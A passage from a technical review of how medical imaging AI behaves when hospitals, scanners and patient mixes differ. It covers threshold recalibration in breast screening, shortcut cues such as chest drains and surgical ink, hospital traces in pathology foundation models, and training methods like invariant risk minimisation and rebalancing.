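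Kelly and colleagues point to several changes in the eight years since the data for the thresholds were collected: newer machines, human readers who recalled fewer healthy women, and a different mix of cases. They did not measure how much each contributed. Cancer was also more common in the second live period than in the first, and recall rates varied considerably from week to week, so even the effect of the new threshold is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues expect a new threshold to be enough for moderate changes, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

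### One threshold for three makes of machine

In the London trial, the scores had become too high, and a surge of recalls made this obvious. Scores can also become too low, as happened in a Swiss screening programme. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023, from six sites that used Siemens, Philips and GE machines. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE machines and 3 on the Philips machines.

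A single threshold of 23 maximised sensitivity plus specificity across all the images. The researchers then chose the best threshold for each machine.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 |
| Sensitivity, shared threshold | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Specificity, shared threshold | 76.9% | 95.4% | 77.6% |
| Own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |
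| Specificity, own threshold | 87.6% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

With the shared threshold, the system missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images. With a lower threshold, it missed eight. The two radiologists and their consensus meeting had missed two. Using separate thresholds also cut the share of all mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, mostly by reducing false alarms on the other two machines.

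Blum and colleagues describe the system's performance on the Philips machine as poor even after this adjustment, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on such a machine. They suspect the cause is a lack of suitable training images, because a company executive told them that the training data came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

However, the evidence that the system ranked Philips images less accurately is weak. With separate thresholds, Youden's index, which combines sensitivity and specificity, was 0.69 for Philips, 0.75 for Siemens and 0.74 for GE. The Philips sensitivity is based on only 35 cancers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 90%. The programme could also lower the Philips threshold further, because the system flagged only 8.4% of those images, compared with 17.2% of GE's. That would find more cancers but cause more false alarms. The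 researchers chose and tested their thresholds on the same images, so the adjusted figures are probably a little optimistic for all three machines.

At the shared threshold, the system flagged 5% of the Philips mammograms and more than 22% of the others. The cause of this difference is less clear than the danger it poses. Staff are less likely to complain about too few flags than about too many, and the missed cancers may not come to light for months or years. Blum and colleagues report that neither the programme nor its radiologists initially knew that scores differed so much between the three machines, although the system was licensed for all of them.

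### Which patients bear the loss

A change in the mix of patients can also look like a threshold problem. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) studied software that detects blood clots in the arteries of the lungs, using 30,678 CT scans ordered to check for such clots, from 17 facilities of one US health system. Sensitivity was 86.8%, compared with the 94.9% that the manufacturer had reported to the FDA from 499 cases. For a second program from the same company, which detects clots on scans ordered for other reasons, sensitivity was 73.5%, compared with a reported 89.7%.

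The first program's specificity, by contrast, was higher in use (99.1%) than in its FDA submission, for which the preprint gives two different figures (94.0% and 90.1%). Youden's index was 0.86 in use and either 0.89 or 0.85 in the submission, so the program may have separated patients about as well as before, but with a stricter threshold.

The program's sensitivity varied widely with the type of clot. It found 99.3% of the very large clots that straddle the main artery's fork, but 72.9% of those in the smallest branches it was tested on. It found 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of non-acute ones. In this health system, 12% of patients with clots had non-acute ones. If that share were 30%, overall sensitivity would fall from 86.8% to about 82% with the same software, scanner and threshold. The FDA summary omits the size and age of the clots in the manufacturer's test, so it's impossible to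 work out how much of the drop is due to differences in the clots. Mansuri and colleagues could not confirm that the hospitals were using the version the FDA had cleared, and they describe the comparison as illustrative.

One fracture detector's overall performance held across hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a study from August 2026 of RBfracture, a commercial program that looks for broken bones in the arms and legs. Researchers tested it on 500 consecutive patients at each of three hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Because the patients were consecutive, they were not hand-picked as clear examples. Sensitivity was between 80% and 86% and specificity between 93% and 96%, with no statistically significant differences between the hospitals.

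For wrists, hands and fingers, though, sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two (p = 0.004). The program missed a quarter of these fractures at the first hospital, roughly three to four times the share it missed at the others. An emergency department that sees many injured hands would care more about this figure than the average, much as the chest drains mattered more than the overall AUC in the pneumothorax study. The cause isn't known, and a single subgroup result needs to be replicated.

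The program still helped the people using it. Twelve clinicians, including junior and senior radiologists and emergency physicians, read cases from their own hospitals with and without the program's marks. Their sensitivity was 11 percentage points higher with the marks, and their specificity hardly changed. The study did not track patient outcomes.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

Most of these studies compare the software's output with a diagnosis that is already known. The Swedish MASAI trial instead randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the system's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the radiologists could see the places it had marked. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers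 (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. The trial therefore mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common, as they would if the system led radiologists to miss dangerous tumours. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reporting 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could explain the difference, but the result met the trial's standard for ruling out a meaningful increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

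This is much stronger evidence of benefit than any AUC. But the trial used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, so it could not have revealed a problem like the one in Switzerland. When Ciurescu and colleagues combined MASAI with two other prospective trials, the estimated gain in detection fell to 13%, with an interval from a 17% loss to a 55% gain.

Their review also shows that average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the next programme. Across 14 studies and 1.2 million examinations, AI systems working alone had a pooled AUC of 0.890 (confidence interval 0.858 to 0.915). That interval describes uncertainty about the average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result is likely to fall, is wider, from 0.731 to 0.960. Newer studies did not report reliably higher accuracy than older ones (p = 0.79).

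### Images that never receive a score

All these figures leave out patients whose images the software can't process or the researchers can't use. Mansuri and colleagues excluded 20% of their scans (8,127 of 40,490) because the radiologist had described the quality as inadequate, often due to badly timed contrast dye, and another 4% because the report was inconclusive. The Swiss study excluded 4,256 of its original 28,016 mammograms because one site's machine was incompatible with the software until September 2023, and another 485 because of technical faults or incomplete images.

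*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how nurses used Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand. The nurses photographed each patient's retina and uploaded the image for an immediate result. A good photograph requires a dark room so that the pupil widens, but most of the clinics had no room they could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also caused queues.

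Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but the clinics then had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Some patients would have had to take time off work and travel far for an appointment they might not need.

The system itself was accurate on good photographs. A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022), used it to screen 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in Thailand. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the same images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs.

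The London screening services needed a new threshold, and the chest models that ranked Stanford's patients no better than chance needed new training. Neither change would have helped a nurse in Thailand working in a bright room with a slow internet connection. Kelly and colleagues found similar obstacles in the NHS, where eight of the nine services they interviewed still tracked readings on paper, and the national screening software couldn't record the AI's results automatically.

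Such obstacles can cause more missed diagnoses than the software's own errors. Suppose 100 patients with retinopathy visit a clinic, the system rejects the images of 21, and its sensitivity is 90% for the rest. It will find 71 and miss eight. If half of the 21 never reach the specialist, another ten or eleven will go undiagnosed, and the system's measured sensitivity will not include them.

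## Do large pretrained models avoid the problem?

Most of the models described so far learnt a single task from labelled images, often from only a few hospitals. Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Pretraining doesn't require images labelled with diagnoses, so it can use far more images than anyone could label, from more scanners and hospitals. Diagnostic software built this way generally stays more accurate on unfamiliar images than older networks do. But foundation models also encode which hospital an image came from, and software built on them can learn to use that as a shortcut.

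### From unlabelled images to a diagnosis

Much of the research concerns pathology, where laboratories slice and stain tissue samples, then scan the slides as digital images. Stains and scanners vary, so the same tissue can look pinker or sharper at one hospital than at another.

During pretraining, the network learns from tasks whose answers are already in the images. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of these tasks. In one, 75% of an image is blanked out and the network is trained to fill in the missing pixels. In another, the network is trained to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same image and different embeddings for other images. An embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent an image, and it contains 512 to 1,536 numbers in the 18 public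 models the paper examines.

A developer can then adapt the foundation model quickly by computing the embeddings of some labelled images and fitting a small classifier to them, often with one weight for each number in the embedding. The foundation model's own parameters stay fixed unless the developer also adjusts them, which is called fine-tuning.

Broader training data should help because a model's scores are unreliable for images unlike any it was trained on, and a collection from dozens of laboratories leaves fewer such images. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* makes this argument for pathology models, but also cites an independent benchmark in which these models' performance still varied appreciably between sites.

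Large pretrained models may not avoid the problem. Most leading pathology models were trained on slides from one institution or a few health systems, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Pretraining also can't distinguish disease from staining, because it rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the images, as Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. A laboratory's shade of pink recurs in all its slides, and capturing this colour helps the network fill in missing pixels.

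### Do images group by cancer or by hospital?

Researchers can see what an embedding records by looking at an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings. Suppose a breast cancer image from hospital A has these ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3 | 1 |
| Colon cancer | 5 | 1 |

Four neighbours show the same cancer, but eight come from the same hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this comparison into a robustness index:

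R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

In the example, R is 4/8, or 0.5. The researchers counted the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and added up the counts before dividing. An index above 1 means neighbours share an image's cancer type more often than its hospital. Neighbours that share both are counted in both the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the index towards 1.

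Ten pathology foundation models were tested on 2,000 small patches of tissue, covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h reached 0.93 and Phikon-v2 reached 0.74. A simple classifier fitted to Phikon-v2's embeddings identified the cancer type for 83% of the patches and the medical centre for 99.3%.

De Jong and colleagues also checked whether the centre affected diagnoses. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours. In the example above, the vote would wrongly favour colon cancer by six to four, and five of the six misleading neighbours come from hospital A. They analysed errors only for breast and colon cancer because all five centres had supplied both. If the centre were irrelevant, about one in five misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. The share was higher for all ten models. For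 Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the patch.

A larger benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. It uses a revised index that counts only the neighbours for which disease and hospital point in different directions:

RI = same disease, other hospital / (same disease, other hospital + other disease, same hospital)

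This index runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is 1/(1 + 5), or 0.17, so a PathoROB score can't be compared directly with one of the original scores. Kömen and colleagues, who built the benchmark, tested 20 foundation models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.69). This supports the argument for broader data, although models trained on more images often differ in other ways.

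The revised index has its own weakness, because an image contributes nothing if each of its counted neighbours matches it on both disease and hospital or on neither. On PathoROB's lymph node images, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of images contributed, depending on the model. Two models' scores can therefore be based on largely different sets of images.

### Does a model that records the hospital also use it?

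A fitted classifier can ignore hospital differences that affect a vote among neighbours. Suppose an embedding contains only two numbers. The first is 10 for hospital A and −10 for hospital B, and the second is 1 for a tumour and −1 for normal tissue. A tumour image from hospital A is then 2 units from that hospital's normal images but 20 units from hospital B's tumour images. Its nearest neighbours all come from hospital A, and the PathoROB index is 0. Yet a classifier that gives the first number a weight of zero will be right about every image from both hospitals.

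The labelled images used for adaptation determine whether training finds that classifier. If each hospital supplies half of the tumour images and half of the normal ones, the first number doesn't predict the label, and its weight stays at zero if it starts there. If hospital A supplies 90% of the tumour images and 10% of the normal ones, the calculation used earlier for the printed marker gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4 for the first number and 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 for the second. The weight on the hospital therefore initially grows eight times as fast as the weight on the second number.

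Grisi and colleagues tested this with 20 pathology models. They gave each image a margin that compares its distance to two kinds of neighbour, averaged over the five nearest of each:

margin = (d_hospital − d_disease) / (d_hospital + d_disease)

Here d_hospital is the distance to images from the same hospital with a different diagnosis, and d_disease is the distance to images with the same diagnosis from other hospitals. A positive margin means the disease matters more than the hospital. In the two-number example, the margin is (2 − 20)/(2 + 20) = −0.82. The researchers measured distance by the angle between embeddings, but the principle is the same.

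On the lymph node images, all 20 models captured information about both tumours and the medical centre. A vote among neighbours identified tumours with 93% to 99% accuracy and the centre with 91% to 100%. But the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH. The researchers then trained classifiers on sets of images in which the centre predicted the diagnosis increasingly well. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy as the link between centre and diagnosis strengthened. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on centres in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones, where other differences also affected accuracy.

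They found a similar contrast among four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide. The centre could be identified almost perfectly from all four models' embeddings. But when the researchers introduced the shortcut, classifiers built on MOOZY and PRISM lost on average 6.5% and 7.8% of their advantage over chance, while those built on TITAN and Prov-GigaPath lost 18.9% and 24.5%.

All the foundation models record which hospital an image came from, so that fact alone hardly distinguishes one from another. It also doesn't imply that the software uses the hospital to make its diagnosis. How strongly a model records the hospital is more informative. Among the 20 models, those in which an image's neighbours most accurately revealed its hospital nearly always had the lowest margins. Even in Virchow2, which had the best average margin, 13% of images had a zero or negative margin, compared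 with 99% in Hibou-L.

Two other results also give reason not to read too much into neighbours. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven models on grading prostate cancer in small patches of tissue. HistoEncoder, a model pretrained on prostate tissue, most strongly encoded which slide a patch came from, and a classifier could use its output to name the correct slide for 90.3% of patches. It also had the highest grading accuracy on slides left out of training, 59.7%. The test used only nine slides, all from one institution, so it did not measure the effect of differences between hospitals, but it shows that a model can strongly encode the source slide and still grade new slides more accurately than other models.

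Second, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that, on average, two public models shared fewer than one of a chest radiograph's ten nearest neighbours. But a simple linear conversion between two models' embeddings, fitted without labels, let classifiers built for one model work on the other with 98.7% of their original AUC. Models that arrange images very differently can therefore contain much the same diagnostic information, in a form that a simple classifier can use.

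### Bigger models and more varied images

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with two older networks, both ResNets. They fitted a simple classifier to each model's embeddings and tested it on four sets of tissue images. In one experiment, they distorted the images with noise, blur, different stains and other changes, and searched for the distortions that did the most harm within a set limit. The foundation models generally withstood these distortions better than the ResNets.

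Another experiment grouped similar images and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that the test images were unlike the training images. Every model was less accurate than with a random split. The AUC of the better foundation models, such as Virchow2 and UNI2, fell by about 0.07 on average, while that of ResNets and some early foundation models fell by up to 0.36. On one dataset, the random split could put images of the same patient in both sets, which inflated the original AUC and accounts for part of the drop.

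Robustness to distortions improved modestly from small to medium-sized models and levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. Models with more than a billion parameters did no better, and sometimes slightly worse. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that the variety and quality of the pretraining images now matter more than size. Their experiments are consistent with this but can't prove it, because the models differed in many ways at once.

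Models that resist distortion can also be sensitive to which hospital an image came from. Phikon-v2 was among the best models in the distortion tests but scored only 0.02 out of 1 on PathoROB's lymph node images. Pretraining on pathology images can even increase this sensitivity. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a model pretrained on ordinary photographs, and its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly less accurate than all of them at recognising tumours.

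Large pretrained models can give encouraging results on a specific diagnostic task. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* describes a test of how controlled changes in stain and scanner affect the diagnosis of soft tissue tumours, which are rare and varied. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN performed fairly well, particularly when the researchers added a few slides with different stains to the training data.

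### Fine-tuning a model to ignore the stain

Since the hospital's traces come largely from stains and scanners, developers can try to remove them from the foundation model itself. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* presents SPECTRA, a method that uses tissue samples that a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Training gives the network a patch from one combination of stain and scanner and requires it to find the same spot among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 share a stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the match. The method trains small additions to the network that amount to less than 5% of its parameters.

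*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains. The table gives the average PathoROB index for the five models that both teams fine-tuned.

| | Before | After SPECTRA | After Filiot and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
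| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The index rose for all seven models in the SPECTRA experiments and for all ten that Filiot and colleagues tested. Most ended near 0.9, but the original Phikon rose only from 0.48 to 0.63. None of the five centres in the lymph node data had supplied images for Filiot and colleagues' fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new hospitals. But Filiot's team, which works for the company Waiv, hasn't disclosed how its method works, and nobody else can yet reproduce it. SPECTRA's code is public, but its developers used PathoROB to decide when to stop training, so their PathoROB scores are somewhat optimistic.

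A higher robustness index is useful only if diagnoses improve too. SPECTRA raised every model's average AUC by 0.009 to 0.038 on 38 slide classification tasks that weren't used to decide when to stop training. All seven models still averaged below 0.70, so an index of 0.9 doesn't mean that a model is accurate. On one collection, accuracy fell by about five percentage points in nearly every comparison. The fine-tuned models may have lost a shortcut that worked on those images or real information about the tissue, and the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

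Calibration also worsened for four of the seven models, so a hospital that switches to a more robust foundation model may still need a new threshold. In an experiment by Thiringer and colleagues, cited in the SPECTRA paper, changing the scanner altered the calibration of pathology models' scores for identical slides, while the AUC stayed largely stable, as in breast screening.

### Drains, wires and ink

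The evidence on chest radiographs is less developed. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that agreement between models about which radiographs are similar depended more on the source of the images and the angle of the X-ray than on the medical findings. They also asked two radiologists which of two radiographs was clinically closer to a third. No model matched the radiologists' choices significantly more often than chance.

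Some foundation models learn from radiology reports as well as images. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues tested one of them, MedCLIP, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026). They froze the part of the model that processes images and fitted classifiers to detect pneumothorax on the NIH radiographs, the collection in which an earlier model had done far better on patients who already had a chest drain. The AUC was 0.840 among patients with a drain and 0.812 among those without.

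This gap is much smaller than the earlier model's 0.17, but the comparisons differ because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Within each group, a drain couldn't help separate patients with a pneumothorax from those without, so a classifier that looked only for drains would have scored 0.5. The figures show that the classifier detected something besides drains, but not how much it relied on them.

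The evidence that it did rely on them is indirect. The researchers attached classifiers at 17 points along the network and found that confidence for the different groups of patients diverged only in the later layers. In a previous experiment, artificial shortcuts confined to one spot in the image had also emerged in those layers. But real signs of a pneumothorax are also confined to part of the image and might emerge in the same layers. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program generated the labels for patients without a pneumothorax, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. The finding that the classifiers were overconfident doesn't depend on those labels.

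Large multimodal models accept images and text and answer in words. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which visual features affect the answers. The researchers first use a separate program to estimate how strongly each image shows each of some 20,000 concepts, such as "hair" or "tattoo". They then find the pattern of activity inside the multimodal model that accompanies each concept and calculate how strengthening that pattern would change the answer.

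This differs from checking which features accompany a given answer, since a printed marker can accompany most "pneumonia" answers even if the model ignores it. The researchers tested both approaches on models they had deliberately trained with a misleading cue. Their method identified the direction of the cue's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation alone.

When researchers used a multimodal model to separate normal from abnormal chest radiographs, one of the top-ranked concepts was "wiring". The images that showed it most strongly contained pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Like surgical ink on a mole, these are signs that doctors already considered the patient ill. From the ranking alone, the model's reliance on wiring is only a hypothesis, because a concept's name may not match what the model responds to.

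Janizek and colleagues tested the hypotheses on photographs of skin by editing the images. Adding blue and purple dots, like a surgeon's ink marks, to pictures of plain skin made the open model OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct more likely to answer "malignant". When the prompt included example cases, the effect persisted on darker skin but disappeared on lighter skin, so a model's use of a shortcut can depend on the prompt. A related model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower probabilities of cancer for skin on the face, neck or scalp than for a plain skin background, so a doctor using it could miss cancers in those places.

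OpenFlamingo dates from 2023, and these versions have only three or four billion parameters, so the results can't show how current general-purpose models behave. The ranking method also needs access to a model's internal values, which companies don't provide for models offered only through an online service. A hospital could still test any system without that access by adding ink dots or a monitor lead to an image, submitting the original and edited versions, and comparing the answers.

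## Can causal or shift-resistant training remove the problem?

Ordinary training reduces average error using whatever cues the images contain, including ink, chest drains and traces of a particular hospital. Researchers have therefore changed the training procedure to favour cues likely to hold at other hospitals. These methods can work well against a shortcut that developers know about and have recorded. But each relies on an assumption about how hospitals differ that the training images usually can't confirm.

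### A marker and a lesion sign

Suppose two equally large hospitals supply images for training a skin cancer classifier, and half of the images at every hospital show cancer. The classifier can use two cues: a real sign in the lesion, such as an irregular border, and a marker that staff place beside some lesions. A cue agrees with the diagnosis if it is present in a patient with cancer or absent in one without cancer.

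| Agreement with the diagnosis | Hospital A | Hospital B | A and B pooled | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion sign | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Marker | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |

Training on the pooled images favours the marker. If the two cues err independently, the most accurate rule for these images uses the marker alone, because the marker is right 65% of the time when the cues disagree. That rule is right for 85% of patients at the training hospitals but for 10% at the new one, where staff mostly mark harmless lesions.

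A rule based on the lesion sign is right for 75% of patients at every hospital. Compared with a rule based on the marker, it is 10 percentage points less accurate at the training hospitals and 65 points more accurate at the new one. The lesion rule is more accurate only where the marker's agreement falls below 75%, so at a hospital where the marker agreed in 80% of cases, the marker would still be the better cue.

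### Requiring the same relation at every hospital

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the difference between hospitals A and B. It looks for image features for which the same final classifier works best at every training hospital, and among those it picks the features with the lowest penalty. For images with the marker, the best score is 0.90 at hospital A and 0.80 at hospital B, so no single score is best at both. For images with the lesion sign, the best score is 0.75 at both hospitals, so IRM selects the lesion sign.

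Ordinary training misses this difference because it averages over the hospitals. If the marker is the only cue, marked images end up with a score of 0.85. For these images, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the score is the score minus the share that show cancer, which is −0.05 at hospital A and +0.05 at hospital B. The slopes cancel, so training stops at 0.85. In practice, IRM adds a penalty that grows with the square of each hospital's slope, and these squares can't cancel because both are positive.

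IRM assumes that the real sign has the same relation to the disease at every hospital and that the shortcut's relation to it varies. If the marker had agreed with the diagnosis in 85% of cases at both hospitals, it would have looked as stable as the lesion sign, and IRM would have kept it. If hospital B saw patients at an earlier stage and the lesion sign agreed with the diagnosis in only 70% of cases there, a strict version of IRM would have rejected the lesion sign along with the marker.

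### Giving some images more weight

Another approach keeps ordinary training but changes how much each image counts. Suppose the pooled collection has 1,000 images with cancer and 1,000 without. The marker appears in 850 of the images with cancer and in 150 of the others. Rebalancing gives each of the 300 exceptions (cancer without a marker, or a marker without cancer) about 5.7 times the weight of any other image. The marker then agrees with the diagnosis in only half of the weighted images, so it no longer helps predict the diagnosis, while the lesion sign still agrees in 75%.

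This works only if somebody has recorded which images contain the marker, and it does nothing about unrecorded shortcuts. It also needs enough exceptions. If there were only three, each would count hundreds of times, and the model could memorise them.

Importance weighting, the correction for population shift described earlier, doesn't require a record of the marker. It uses unlabelled images from the new hospital to give more weight to training images that resemble them, but it assumes that P(Y|X) is the same at both places, which is false here. The two cues disagree in 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the new hospital's images, so the method roughly doubles the weight of the training images in which they disagree. But the labels on those images come from hospitals where the marker is usually right, so the weighted model still relies on the marker.

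*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with a hypothetical sepsis model. The model's inputs have a different distribution at a second hospital, and importance weighting barely improves its accuracy. The shift occurs because the second hospital's monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient, so the remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

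### Making the hospitals look alike

Domain adaptation also uses unlabelled images from the new hospital, but it changes the network's embedding of each image. In a common version, one classifier predicts the disease from the embedding and another predicts the hospital. Training adjusts the network to lower

penalty for the diagnosis − λ × penalty for naming the hospital

where λ sets how much the second term counts. If the method succeeds, the hospital classifier can only guess.

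This assumes that the same embedding then implies the same probability of disease at every hospital. In the example, half of the images at every hospital contain the marker, so an embedding that records only the marker has the same distribution everywhere. It satisfies the objective perfectly but gives 10% accuracy at the new hospital. Unlabelled images can't show that the marker's association with disease has reversed there.

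A few labelled images from the new hospital could show which feature still agrees with the diagnosis there. In 20 such images, the marker would agree about twice and the lesion sign about 15 times. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out how many labelled cases developers need. In their setting, partial causal knowledge suggests several sets of features that might be stable. Developers train one candidate model on each set, using plentiful data from the old hospitals, and then use the labelled cases from the new hospital to choose or combine candidates.

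The smaller the gap between the candidates' errors at the new hospital, the more cases are needed. With a gap one tenth as large, the researchers' method needs about ten times as many cases, and a simple comparison of average errors may need a hundred times as many. If there are too few cases for the size of the gap, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large. The proofs cover linear regression, which is far simpler than an image network. They require enough data from the old hospitals and limits on how much the inputs differ.

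### Separating the disease from a known shortcut

Feature disentanglement divides the embedding into two parts. The network has to predict the disease from one part and the shortcut from the other, and training lowers

penalty for both predictions + λ × dependence between the two parts

The dependence term is zero when neither part carries any information about the other. One measure of dependence, distance correlation, compares the distances between images in one part of the embedding with the distances between the same images in the other. Training with this term assumes that developers have labelled the shortcut and that the signs of disease don't depend on it.

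*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) compared such methods. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest radiographs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. The researchers chose the training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. Another was to detect drusen (small deposits beneath the retina), with an artificial change to the image as the shortcut.

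They tested each model on images where the shortcut and the disease were unrelated, and on images where the training association was reversed. The table gives the average AUCs over five training runs.

| | Effusion, unrelated | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, unrelated | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
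| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Adversarial training uses the domain adaptation formula above, with the shortcut in place of the hospital. Mutual information is another measure of dependence.

With ordinary training, the effusion model did slightly worse than chance when the association was reversed. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the lost performance, and the more complex methods added almost nothing on this task. On the drusen task, combining rebalancing with distance correlation did better than rebalancing alone (0.98 against 0.90), although the results of rebalancing varied a lot between runs. Training on the radiographs took 52 minutes with mutual information, compared with two minutes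 for rebalancing and three for the combination.

Rebalancing left information about sex in the part of the embedding meant for the disease. A vote among an image's nearest neighbours in that part identified the patient's sex correctly 67% of the time, compared with 85% after ordinary training, 54% after the combined method and 50% by chance. As with the pathology models that encoded the hospital, the presence of this information doesn't mean that the diagnosis relies on it.

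The gains also depended on the strength of the shortcut. On the drusen task, the methods helped little until the shortcut matched the diagnosis in about 90% of the training images.

These results are good, but they apply to a single shortcut that had been identified and labelled in every image. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a model may rely on another shortcut once training has suppressed the first. Their test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiment measured resistance to a changed association, not accuracy at a new hospital.

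### When hospital and diagnosis coincide

The strongest association between shortcut and disease in the benchmark was 98%. In a collection of 10,000 images, that still leaves 200 exceptions from which a model can learn to distinguish the two. Some early COVID-19 collections had hardly any exceptions.

Suppose every image with cancer comes from hospital A and every image without cancer comes from hospital B. Rebalancing can't give more weight to hospital A's harmless lesions because there are none. Domain adaptation and disentanglement can't remove everything that identifies the hospital without also removing everything that identifies the cancer, since the hospital and cancer labels match on every image. IRM doesn't help either, because a classifier that recognises hospital A's camera is right about every image at both hospitals and is therefore the best possible classifier at each.

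If all the tumour images come from hospital A and all the images of harmless lesions come from another source, a pattern found only in hospital A's images could come from the tumours or from the camera. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and more images from the same two sources wouldn't change that. Developers can separate the explanations by collecting images of harmless lesions at hospital A. Otherwise they need knowledge from outside the data, for example that a pattern in the corner of the photograph can't be part of a tumour.

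### Using medical knowledge to choose a method

In March, Butler and colleagues published a framework for using such knowledge before training. Developers first define what the model should predict and where hospitals will use it. They then draw a causal diagram that includes the differences between those places. Before choosing a training method, they check whether enough stable cues remain and whether the necessary data are available.

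The researchers use surgical ink on skin as an example. The disease changes how the skin looks, which affects both the photograph and the doctor's decision to mark the lesion. Local habits also affect that decision, so the link between disease and ink may not hold at other hospitals, though the link between disease and the skin's appearance in the photograph should. Developers can paint out the ink in the training images, or train on images from several hospitals with different marking habits. Either way, they have to check that the model is still accurate enough without the ink.

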